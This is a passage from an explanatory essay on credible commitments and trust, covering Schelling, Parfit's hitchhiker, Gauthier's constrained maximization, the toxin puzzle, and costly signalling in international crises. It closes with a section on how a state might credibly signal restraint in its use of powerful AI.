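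In Bagwell's game, such a leader would choose S exactly half the time. The follower is then indifferent, and if she breaks the tie in his favour by choosing S, he averages (5 + 6) / 2 = 5.5, more than he gets by always choosing S.

But if the follower has to estimate the odds from an odd number of past choices, S will be in the minority half the time, and she will then answer with C. The leader averages 3.5 in those cases and 5.5 in the others, or 4.5 overall. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) prove in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* that in most games where one side's gain is not simply the other's loss, even the slightest uncertainty about the odds reduces the value of an ideal commitment that involves mixing.

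Their remedy is to move the odds slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent. The table applies this to Bagwell's payoffs, with a follower who responds to the frequencies she has seen.

| Past choices seen | Best probability of S | Leader's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 5 | about 0.85 | 5.10 |
| 25 | about 0.70 | 5.27 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 5.50 |

A leader with a short visible record has to behave more consistently than one with a long record, and his loss is the difference between his payoff and 5.5. Muthukumar and Sahai also show that a leader can gain only a little by exploiting the follower's sampling errors to mislead her.

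However, the follower in this model assumes that the leader always acts with the same probabilities. The model doesn't cover a party that behaves well until its record is long enough and then changes. To suspect such a change, an observer would need evidence beyond the record, such as evidence of the party's character.

An opponent may also see only part of an act. A burglar, for example, can see where the guards stand but not whether anyone is watching the cameras. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies games of this kind. When the part that matters is hidden, the parties have the harder problem of hidden performance.

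### Performance that nobody can check

A party cannot stake its reputation on an outcome that is, in Schelling's words, "inherently not observable". A low chance of detection, q, also weakens the incentive to keep a promise. Negotiators can deliberately make an outcome unobservable. Suppose a union has publicly sworn to get $2 an hour, and the employer offers less money plus fringe benefits whose wage equivalent nobody can calculate. The union can now settle without visibly giving way. But the union's oath was a weak commitment if the employer could see from the start that it had this way out.

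Threats have a similar problem, and Schelling's remedy is to attach them to visible acts instead of intentions. Authorities concerned about the use of weapons can punish people for carrying them, which they can see. Someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog can threaten a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it, even though the steps themselves are harmless. Such a rule also punishes people who meant no harm, and anyone who finds a way to do the harm without the visible act escapes punishment.

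A vague line avoids some of this unfairness but makes the threat less credible. After a breach, neither side wants the punishment, so both will look for an interpretation in which the line was never crossed. Schelling's example is the American commitment to defend Formosa, now Taiwan, which left unclear whether the island of Quemoy was covered.

The opponent must also be able to recognise the punishment. In 1950, the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan of aid to Europe, said it would give more to countries with especially sound policies and less to those without them. It had not yet set the base amounts, which would require judgement. A country that received $95 million could not tell whether the agency had cut $5 million from a base of $100 million or added $5 million to a base of $90 million. Schelling says that this incentive scheme "suffered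 from implausibility", since nobody could check afterwards whether the agency had applied it.

The agency could have solved this problem by publishing the base figures, or a formula for them, before announcing the incentive. Doing so would have limited its freedom to respond to circumstances, such as a bad harvest in a country whose formula didn't account for one.

Using a visible proxy to judge whether a promise has been kept also has drawbacks. An employer who cannot see theft may treat stock losses above a certain limit as proof of it. Honest staff then suffer when breakages push losses over the limit, and a careful thief can go undetected by keeping losses below it.

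When no good proxy exists, the parties may be able to remove the means of cheating. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. Neither country then has to trust or watch the other, but both lose whatever else the island was good for. A less destructive method is to make the promiser share the danger. Schelling recalls that the ancients drank wine from the same glass to show that it was not poisoned.

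Some promises have no remedy of either kind. Two countries may sincerely agree not to discriminate against each other, but Schelling argues that the agreement will work only if they can define it in objective terms that someone can supervise. Otherwise they have to leave it out of the bargain, even if both want it.

The kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner has a slightly different problem. He will probably find out if the prisoner informs on him, but only when the police arrive, when he can do little about it. The prisoner also can never show that he has kept his promise, only that he has not broken it yet, because the promise has no end date.

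Schelling does find a grim way out. The prisoner can confess to the kidnapper something he has done that would expose him to blackmail or, if there is no such thing, commit such an act in front of him. Either would make his promise of silence believable, but it would also give the kidnapper a permanent hold over him that could be used for other purposes.

Schelling cites John Collier's story "Wet Saturday", in which a man who has stumbled on a murder is forced at gunpoint to leave his fingerprints and other evidence, so that the police will blame him if they find the body. The murderer then cheats him. In Schelling's view, the man should have insisted on evidence that incriminated them both.

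## Trustworthy dispositions that others can partly read

The kidnapper in Schelling's example could have freed his prisoner without blackmail if he had been able to see that the prisoner was someone who keeps his oaths. A promise can be credible because of what other people can tell about the promiser's character, even when they will have no way to enforce it afterwards.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a case that later writers call Parfit's hitchhiker. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises her a great reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he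 knows that he would not pay. The driver can see this, so she leaves him to spend the night in the desert.

The driver has made no mistake, since the man's reliability, r, and his perceived reliability, p, are both 0. The man would have been better off if he were trustworthy, meaning disposed to keep promises even when keeping them is worse for him.

Parfit argues that the man in the desert cannot simply decide to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To make this decision, the man would have to believe that he will sometimes act against his own interests, which he does not believe in the example.

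*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, by Academian and Heighn, quotes a better-known version in which the man is about to die of thirst and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is very good at reading faces. Because the stakes are higher, the man would be better off trustworthy even if the driver were much worse at reading faces. Suppose the rescue is worth V to the man and the reward costs him R, and that the driver picks up a trustworthy man with probability h and an untrustworthy one with probability f. A trustworthy man can expect to gain h(V − R) and an untrustworthy one fV, so the trustworthy man is better off when h/f exceeds V/(V − R). If the man would give $300 to avoid a night in the desert and the reward is $100, h/f must exceed 1.5. If he values his life at $1,000,000 and the reward is $1,000, h/f must exceed only about 1.001.

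### Gauthier's argument

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that this kind of trustworthiness is rational for people in general. His opponent is the "Foole" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever breaking it pays. Gauthier's argument has roughly five steps:

1. Two people can often do better by making an agreement and keeping it than by each acting alone.
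2. People will make such agreements only with those they expect to keep them.
3. People can tell who is disposed to keep agreements, at least more often than by guessing.
4. A disposition to keep agreements with others who share it can therefore bring more, on average, than a disposition to break them whenever that pays.
5. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Gauthier compares two kinds of player in this game. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for himself, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she believes are also constrained maximizers, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would.

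Gauthier's constrained maximiser also turns down bad bargains. A "broadly compliant" person, by contrast, will cooperate on any terms that leave her slightly better off than no cooperation at all. Others who recognised this would offer her almost none of the gains from cooperating. Gauthier therefore has the constrained maximiser restrain herself only in agreements that are nearly fair and nearly optimal.

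*Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) sets out Gauthier's calculations. Exploiting someone is worth 1, mutual cooperation u″, non-cooperation u′, and being exploited 0, where u″ is between u′ and 1. Let s be the share of the population who are constrained maximizers.

If people are opaque, so that nobody can read anyone else's disposition, the Foole seems to be right. A straightforward maximizer gets 1 from constrained partners and u′ from the rest. A constrained maximizer gets u″ from constrained partners and, even if she avoids exploitation, no more than u′ from the rest. If u″ = 2/3, u′ = 1/3 and half of all partners are constrained (s = 1/2), the straightforward maximizer averages 2/3 and the constrained maximizer at most 1/2.

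If people are transparent, so that everyone can read everyone else with certainty, no constrained person will cooperate with him. He always gets u′, which is 1/3, while she still averages 1/2.

Gauthier calls real people translucent, rather than opaque or transparent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions by "more than mere guesswork" but without certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

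### The condition for translucent people

Let a be the chance that two constrained people recognise each other and cooperate, and let b be the chance that a constrained person who meets a straightforward maximizer misreads him and ends up exploited. (Gauthier's own letters are p for a, q for b and r for s. In this account p, q and r have other meanings.)

A constrained person starts from u′, the value of non-cooperation. With probability s she meets another constrained person, and with probability a they cooperate, which adds u″ − u′. With probability 1 − s she meets a straightforward maximizer, and with probability b he exploits her, which costs her u′. On average she gets

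u′ + sa(u″ − u′) − (1 − s)bu′.

A straightforward maximizer also starts from u′. He gains 1 − u′ whenever he exploits a constrained person, so he gets

u′ + sb(1 − u′).

Her average is higher when sa(u″ − u′) is greater than sb(1 − u′) + (1 − s)bu′. Dividing both sides by sb(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

a/b > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − s)u′/(s(u″ − u′)).

With u″ = 2/3, u′ = 1/3 and s = 1/2, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3, so a must be more than three times b for the constrained person to do better. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.15, the constrained person averages about 0.41 and the straightforward maximizer about 0.38. If b rises to 0.25, the constrained person averages about 0.39 and the straightforward maximizer about 0.42.

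The first term compares the gain from exploiting a partner with the gain from cooperating. If cooperation were worth only 1/2 instead of 2/3, the required ratio would double to 6. The other term measures the danger from straightforward maximizers, which grows as constrained people become rarer. With the original payoffs, the required ratio works out at 1 + 1/s:

| Constrained share of the population | a/b must exceed |
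| --- | --- |
| 90 per cent | 2.1 |
| 50 per cent | 3 |
| 25 per cent | 5 |
| 10 per cent | 11 |

Constraint may therefore be advantageous only where it is already common, even among people who are equally good at reading each other. If a/b is 4, more than a third of the population must be constrained before constraint is advantageous. A newcomer could use the condition to work out which disposition would serve her best in a given population, but it does not explain how enough people came to be constrained.

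Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the model by adding a case Gauthier leaves out, in which a constrained person misreads another and exploits her by accident. But he argues that even this version works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses a disposition strategically, s results from those choices, so nobody can take it as given.

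Constrained maximization may also not be the most profitable disposition. The philosopher Peter Danielson treated players as computer programs that can read one another before they move. His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only with players who would cooperate if it did and defect if it didn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does as well as constrained maximization against constrained players, defectors and copies of itself, and better against unconditional cooperators, because it exploits them. On Gauthier's own reasoning, then, a rational person who could choose any disposition might choose one less generous than constrained maximization.

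### Frank on emotions

Gauthier's argument depends on people being readable, but he says little about what makes them so. The economist Robert Frank suggested in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions do. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody could catch him. If the feeling also shows in his face or voice, in ways he cannot easily control, others have a reason to trust him.

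An emotion of this kind can raise both r and p. Suppose the man in the desert would rather lose $100 than feel that he had cheated his rescuer. He will pay when he gets home, and if the driver can see that he is honest, she will take him there. A cheat has to work to produce the expression that comes naturally to an honest person, and many other signals also work because they are harder to fake than to give honestly.

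In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can read each other in this way. Participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes and could make promises that nobody would enforce. They then predicted how the others would play in a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone knew during the conversation that the game would follow, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to hide it. Participants still predicted each other's choices better than chance.

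Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three new studies using these parts of the method, reanalysed the data from all the replications they knew of, and confirmed the original finding. Brosig also found above-chance accuracy after leaving out predictions about people who had said they would defect, so the result does not depend only on defectors who announced their plans.

This is good evidence for the third step of Gauthier's argument, but his condition requires much more than accuracy better than chance. Suppose people accept 70 per cent of constrained strangers and 50 per cent of straightforward maximizers, which is clearly better than chance. Two constrained people cooperate only if each accepts the other, so if their judgements are independent, a is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A straightforward maximizer who tries to cheat everyone needs to fool only the other person, so b is 0.5. The ratio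 of a to b is just under 1, but Gauthier's condition requires at least 3 when half the population is constrained.

If people accepted 80 per cent of constrained strangers and 20 per cent of the others, a would be 0.64 and b would be 0.2. The ratio of 3.2 would be just enough. Including the accidental exploitation that Franssen adds changes neither conclusion.

### Whether it is better only to seem trustworthy

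The Foole could accept all this and still say that the best plan is to look constrained and cheat. If he could imitate a constrained person perfectly, others would accept him as often as they accept each other. When a and b are equal, the ratio is 1, and Gauthier's condition fails in every population, because exploiting a partner always gains more than cooperating with one.

Gauthier at first rules out successful impostors by assuming that people are transparent. For translucent people, his answer is that they should learn to detect insincerity. He says constraint can look irrational to someone who does this badly, but the irrationality lies in failing to develop or use the skill. This is sensible advice for a constrained person, but it concedes that a gifted impostor can succeed as long as others lack the skill.

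Frank replies that honesty is hard to imitate. If the muscles and blood vessels that express an emotion are only partly under voluntary control, the easiest way to look honest may be to be honest. This would explain why some of the impostors in his experiment failed, though impostors could get better at it.

Detection and deception may improve together. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* compares this to an arms race in which each side may have to keep improving just to hold its position, though one side could also pull ahead. According to Frank, people put more effort into scrutiny when meeting a cheat would harm them more. By the same logic, cheats might put more effort into manipulation when they stand to gain more from successful cheating.

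Scrutiny also takes effort, so cheats can survive even if a careful observer could always identify them. Suppose that, with Gauthier's payoffs, checking a stranger lowers the checker's payoff by 1/30 and always reveals whether the stranger is a cheat. A constrained person who cooperates without checking loses 1/3 if the stranger is a cheat, since she gets 0 instead of u′. The check is therefore worthwhile only if more than one stranger in ten is a cheat.

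When cheats make up less than about 10 per cent of the population, nobody checks, and they do better than honest people. When they are more common, honest people check, and cheats are left with 1/3. Their share would therefore tend to stay around 10 per cent. Frank likewise expected honest and dishonest people to coexist. A few people can thus do better by seeming trustworthy than by being trustworthy, while most others still benefit from being trustworthy.

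### The toxin puzzle

Even if observers can read a rational person perfectly, he may be unable to have the disposition they are looking for, because he knows he will have no reason to act on it when the time comes.

Kavka (1983) isolates this problem in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will reliably detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you will then be free to change your mind and not drink.

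By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking cannot affect this, so you expect not to drink. But if you expect tonight that you will change your mind tomorrow, you do not really intend to drink. The contract rules out the usual ways of binding yourself, such as a side bet that you would lose by not drinking, and tricks such as hypnosis or making yourself forget the facts.

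Kavka concludes that we cannot always form an intention just because having it would benefit us. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. He argues that reasons for action constrain what we can intend, just as evidence constrains what we can believe.

The man in the desert has the same problem. The driver corresponds to the scanner, and paying the reward corresponds to drinking the toxin. Even if the driver can read his intentions perfectly, that does not help him, because he does not intend to pay.

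One reply is that people can develop a trustworthy disposition gradually instead of producing it on demand. Parfit points out that we can change our motives by developing habits, changing our work, moving house or having children. A man who had spent years becoming someone who keeps his word would not need to form a strange new intention in the desert. If he had also come to care about keeping promises for its own sake, he would most want to pay, and his promise would be closer to what Schelling would call an assurance. This avoids Kavka's puzzle only by changing the man's preferences.

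Gauthier goes further, arguing that even someone who cares only about his own advantage acts rationally when he keeps an agreement that leaves him worse off, because the disposition to keep it was rational. Darwall (2022) notes that Gauthier takes constrained maximization to be the correct theory of rational action, not only a theory that we would benefit from believing. As MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier thinks this argument justifies keeping moral principles on the basis of self-interested rationality alone.

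Parfit accepts that it may be rational to acquire such a disposition but denies that this makes the later acts rational. In a case he names after Schelling, an armed robber orders a man to open the safe that holds his gold. Parfit thinks it could be rational for the man to make himself very irrational for a while, but this would not make what he did in that state rational. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* also denies that a rational intention makes the resulting act rational.

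This objection barely weakens the claim that trustworthy dispositions can benefit the people who have them. If the man in the desert has one, he gets home whether or not philosophers would call his payment rational. The objection matters more if he is rational in Parfit's sense and reconsiders when he arrives, because his reasoning may lead him to abandon the disposition. The driver would then have to judge both whether he is honest now and whether he will still be honest once he is safe.

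Gauthier later moved some way from his 1986 view, according to the description of his selected writings, *Rational Deliberation* (2022). In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he asks whether carrying out a plan leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. The traveller who pays is $100 poorer but has avoided a night in the desert, so he should pay. The person who drinks the toxin is ill for a day but has a million dollars, so she should drink.

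Carrying out a failed threat does not pass this test. In Slantchev's crisis game, player 2 gets −5 by carrying out the threat to escalate, but would have got −1 without making any threat. A rational person could therefore be relied on to keep a promise when breaking it would be better for her, but not to carry out a threat when backing down would be better. Critics can still object that the test compares the act with never having made the commitment, which the agent can no longer choose. In the toxin puzzle, for example, the person already has the million dollars by the afternoon after the scan, and she keeps it whether or not she drinks the toxin.

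## Costly signals

Someone whose face does not reveal his character can still say that he is reliable. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, even if it is false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker may withhold information but cannot lie. A promise about future conduct is usually cheap talk at first, because nobody can check it yet.

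### When talk is enough

Cheap talk can be believable. If two friends want to meet and one says she will be at the north entrance, the other can believe her, because a lie would only make her miss him. When one side's gain is the other's loss, as between two poker players, the listener might as well ignore what the speaker says. Schelling noted this difference in 1960. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, thinking about the cases in between led the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel to their 1982 model of cheap talk.

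For example, a builder inspects a roof and learns what share of it needs replacing, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The homeowner wants to replace exactly that share, while the builder wants to replace that share plus b. Each loses the square of the difference between the share they want replaced and the share that is replaced.

If b is 0, the builder can report the exact share and she can believe him. If b is 0.1, he would exaggerate any exact figure she would believe. But he can still tell her honestly whether the job is small (below 0.3) or large (above 0.3). She then replaces 0.15 of the roof after hearing "small" and 0.65 after hearing "large", the midpoints of the two ranges. When the true share is 0.3, the builder wants 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so he does not mind which she chooses. Below 0.3 he prefers the small job and above it the large one, so he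 has no reason to lie.

With b at 0.01, he can distinguish up to seven sizes of job. With b at 0.1 he can distinguish only two, and once b reaches 0.25 nothing he says about the roof is informative. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* reports a similar pattern in the laboratory, where senders' messages tended to become less informative as preferences diverged.

Promises are often hard to make credible through cheap talk. The builder with a very small job did not want the homeowner to think it was large, but customers want the supplier to expect payment whether or not they will pay. If some form of words made the supplier think payment was more likely, both kinds of customer would use it, and it would stop working.

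### Why the cost must differ

Suppose being believed is worth 5 to both reliable and unreliable parties. If a signal costs a reliable party 2 and an unreliable one 8, the reliable party gains 3 by sending it and the unreliable one would lose 3. Only reliable parties send it, so an observer who sees it knows the sender is reliable.

If being believed is worth 5 to both types and the signal costs each of them 2, both gain 3 by sending it. The observer therefore learns nothing, and p, the observer's probability that the sender is reliable, does not change. If the signal costs each type 8, neither sends it. The signal separates the types when it costs the reliable type less than being believed is worth to it, and costs the unreliable type more.

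Slantchev gives the example of a car warranty in his lecture notes. Suppose a repair costs the manufacturer 10, and a good car has a 20 per cent chance of needing one and a bad car an 80 per cent chance. The warranty then costs the maker of the good car 2 on average and the maker of the bad car 8. If buyers' confidence is worth 5, only the maker of the good car will offer a warranty.

A signal that costs both types the same amount can also separate them if they value being believed differently. This can help with threats, because a state that cares more about a territory is more willing to fight for it and also gains more if its opponent withdraws. With promises, the type that intends to break its word may gain more from being believed. Suppose an honest customer gains 5 from getting goods on credit and a cheat, who never pays for them, gains 12. The cheat would be willing to burn any sum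 that the honest customer would.

A costly signal can be useful even if it doesn't completely separate the types. In Slantchev's game between a challenger and a defender, victory is worth 10 to the challenger, and only a tough challenger will attack if the defender resists. If escalating costs a weak challenger 11, it ends up with −1 even when the defender gives in at once, so it never bluffs. If escalating costs 7, a weak challenger ends up with 3 from a successful bluff and −17 from a failed one.

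Suppose half of all challengers are tough. In equilibrium, a quarter of the weak ones bluff, so a challenger who escalates is tough with 80 per cent probability. At that probability, the defender is indifferent between resisting and giving in. It resists 15 per cent of the time, which is just enough that weak challengers gain nothing on average by bluffing. If escalation were free, it would have to resist half the time. War breaks out when the defender resists a tough challenger, so the cost of escalating reduces the chance of war from 25 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Oddly, this cost does not change how often weak challengers bluff.

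### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares two kinds of costly signal a leader can send. A leader sinks costs by paying for something now, whatever happens later. He ties his hands by arranging to suffer a penalty later only if he breaks his word. Fearon's main example of tied hands is audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home when he backs down from a public threat.

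Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, calls this the distinction between signalling and commitment. A pure sunk cost may be evidence of what a party already intends to do, but it gives the party no new reason to do it. It can therefore change p but not r. Tied hands can change both. Slantchev's weak challenger gets −12 from attacking and −10 from backing down. If a public threat lowers the payoff from backing down by 6, to −16, the challenger will attack instead. The defender now expects war with either type of challenger, which is worth −12 or −15 to it, so it prefers to give in for −10.

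In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. A resolved leader can send a larger signal than an unresolved one would dare to match, so an opponent who sees a smaller signal concludes that the leader is not resolved. Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who has done so cannot easily retreat if his opponent also refuses to give in.

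When performance is hidden, tied hands have a weakness that sunk costs do not, because the penalty applies only if someone discovers the breach. Suppose a party would gain 5 from a pledge it does not mean to keep and would lose 40 if caught, perhaps in future business. If the probability of discovery is q, the party expects to lose 40q, so the penalty deters it only if q exceeds 5/40, or 0.125.

| Detection probability (q) | Expected penalty | Net value of an insincere pledge |
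| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2 | +3 |
| 0.125 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 20 | −15 |

A larger penalty can make up for a low q, but at a q of 0.01 it would have to exceed 500, which may be more than the party has to lose. Mistaken accusations can also deter reliable parties from making the pledge. If observers catch 20 per cent of breaches and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of parties that kept their word, the pledge costs an unreliable party 8 and a reliable one 2, the same as the warranty. If they wrongly accused more than 12.5 per cent, a reliable party would not make the pledge either.

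A party incurs a sunk cost before there is any breach to detect, so the cost itself does not depend on q, although the observer must be able to see it. A low q can still weaken the signal indirectly, because an unreliable party that expects to escape detection gains more from being believed and will accept a higher cost to imitate a reliable one.

### Installment costs and reducible costs

Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in when the party incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the party does later. Quek (2020) separated these two differences in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* and arrived at four kinds of signal.

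| When the party pays | Same cost whatever it does later | Cost depends on whether it keeps its word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Later | Installment cost | Tied hands |

An installment cost is a fixed cost that the party will pay in the future whether or not it keeps its word. If the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek puts the specialised infrastructure for nuclear weapons at existing airbases at $384 million in total, and roughly estimates the upkeep of a single nuclear base in a NATO country at $260 million a year. Sometimes the party cannot avoid the later payments, such as when dismantling the base would cost more than running it. Otherwise, its promise to keep paying is itself a commitment that observers may doubt, and it may need to tie its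 hands to convince them.

A reducible cost is one that a party incurs now but can offset later by doing what it said it would do. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately but suffers less if it goes to war. Quek also compares it to packing one's bags before threatening to move out. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy announced that he was evacuating the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base. One of the last things Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a settlement was a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties.

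The equivalent of a costly signal for a promise is a deposit that the promiser gets back by keeping its word. A deposit can help when breaches are hard to detect, because the parties can agree that the promiser loses it unless it proves that it kept the promise. If such proof is also impossible, honest and dishonest promisers alike lose the deposit, so it becomes a sunk cost.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied these four categories to AI. It gives sustained verification of AI systems as an example of an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as an example of a reducible cost.

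### Military moves

Fearon recognised that pure examples are rare. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens next, but it also improves a state's chances if it fights. Slantchev (2005) modelled both effects in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*.

In one example, a state holds a territory worth 0.6 to it and 0.5 to a rival. War would leave the holder with −0.02 at best, compared with 0 if it gave the territory up, so its threat to fight is not credible at first. It then spends about 0.37 on mobilisation. Giving up would now leave it with −0.37, while fighting would leave it with −0.05 or better. The rival knows the holder will now fight and leaves it alone, so the holder keeps the territory at a net gain of 0.23. Burning 0.37 would not have had this effect, because it would have lowered the holder's payoff equally whether it fought or not, whereas mobilisation bought an army that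 made fighting better than giving up.

Bluffing is possible in this model, unlike in Fearon's. A leader who ties his hands loses nothing if the opponent gives in, so a resolved leader can increase the penalty for backing down until no bluffer would match it. Mobilisation, by contrast, costs money even when it succeeds. A resolved state therefore mobilises only as much as it needs to make the opponent give in, and some less resolved states can afford that much too.

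Slantchev simulated a case in which the holder does not know how much the rival values the territory, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The rival mobilises if its value is at least 0.33 but would fight only if it is at least 0.42, so about 13 per cent of the rivals that mobilise are bluffing. The holder gives in to all of them because the other 87 per cent would fight, and it never learns whether its own rival was bluffing. When he made war much less harmful to the rival, the bluffing disappeared, but the chance of war rose from zero to 19 per cent.

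### Whether receivers respond to cost

All these models assume that the observer draws the right conclusion from a costly signal. Quek (2016) tested this assumption in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, using signalling games with real incentives, played by an online sample and a laboratory sample at MIT. Some senders could pay a cost of 2, on a scale from 0 to 10, to back up a threat. In theory, this cost should have separated resolved senders from unresolved ones. Senders behaved largely as the theory predicts, and those assigned high resolve were more likely to pay. But receivers were just as likely to give in without the payment as with it. Free threats deterred 51 per cent of receivers online and 56 per cent in the laboratory.

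In his later study, Quek asked whether the cost had been too low. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one of the four kinds of signal, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10, and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of signal | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
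| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more credible only when X could recover it. The other three low-cost signals scored slightly below free ones, though these differences could be due to chance. This roughly fits the idea that people took a small payment as a sign of weak resolve. High costs worked better, except that the 0.35 gain from a high installment cost over a free signal was not statistically significant.

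The first column is a reason for caution. At a cost of 0 the four signals are the same, because X neither pays nor recovers anything, yet the scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. Wording alone therefore changed the scores by 1.34 points, more than the 0.85-point change when the sunk cost rose from 0 to 10. Reducible costs show the largest effect partly because they start from the lowest score, and at a cost of 10 they are level with tied hands. The respondents were also judging imaginary countries and had nothing at stake.

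Receivers may also trust a costly signal more than they should. In an experiment reported in *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) found that recipients trusted more often when a promise had taken more effort to make. The senders of these promises were not significantly more trustworthy than others. When Bradley asked recipients directly, however, they did not say that they thought these promises were more trustworthy.

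Costly signals seem to convey reassurance less easily than threats. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans about another country's troop movements. Respondents took the mobilisation of even a small part of its army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not regard the removal of a large part as conciliatory. A state may therefore have to sacrifice more to make others believe a promise of peace than to make them believe a threat.

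### Audience costs

Audience costs make a leader's threat credible only if voters would punish him for backing down and the opponent knows it. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that these conditions rarely hold in crises, because leaders avoid threats that leave them no way out and voters care more about the policy than about whether the leader's actions matched his words. Snyder and Borghard also concluded that Khrushchev behaved in 1962 as though he did not understand the political costs that Kennedy's televised speech had created. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

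Defenders of the theory reply that the effect may be hard to see in the historical record. A leader whom voters would punish severely for backing down has good reason not to make an empty threat, so historians seldom see that punishment happen.

Survey experiments avoid this problem by assigning the empty threats at random. In October 2025, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a dispute over an American military base abroad. The leader of Country A did nothing in both versions of the dispute, but in one had first threatened to remove the base by force. Participants then said whether they thought the people of Country A approved of how their leader had handled the dispute.

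The share who thought so was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was 27.1 points when Country A was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This counts against the idea that democracies can tie their hands more effectively because voters can remove their leaders.

The experiment answers part of the critique by showing that members of the public in a threatened country do expect the other side's leader to suffer for backing down. It is weaker evidence about what decision-makers expect in a crisis, and Snyder and Borghard's point was about a decision-maker, Khrushchev. Takei and colleagues also found that, under both kinds of government, the share of participants who expected an attack was more than 20 percentage points higher when there was a threat. But they compared a threat with no threat, so audience costs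 need not explain the increase.

### Removing the option, and parties that change

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which remove the option of doing the harm. Sunk and installment costs are weak signals here, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack and would accept these costs just as readily. Tied hands and reducible costs are more promising in principle, but the penalty for breaking the commitment would have to outweigh the gains from overwhelming power, and a state with that much power might no longer care about its reputation. A foreclosure guarantee could take the form of AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities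 or reliably refuse to use them. If adversaries were sure of the guarantee, they would not need to guess at American intentions. However, developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and adversaries would also have to rule out secret systems, harmful inventions made with permitted systems, and successor systems without the guarantee.

Patell and Guest also point out that standard signalling models assume a party's type never changes. Even a perfectly informative signal is only evidence of what the party was like when it sent the signal. Governments and companies change leaders, and the same leader may want different things once he has more power.

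A signal might convince a supplier that a customer is certain to pay. If there is then a 10 per cent chance each year that new management will permanently turn the customer into a cheat, the supplier's estimate of the probability of payment, p, should fall to 0.9 after one year, 0.81 after two and 0.73 after three. A supplier who needs a p of at least 0.8 can rely on the signal for only two years.

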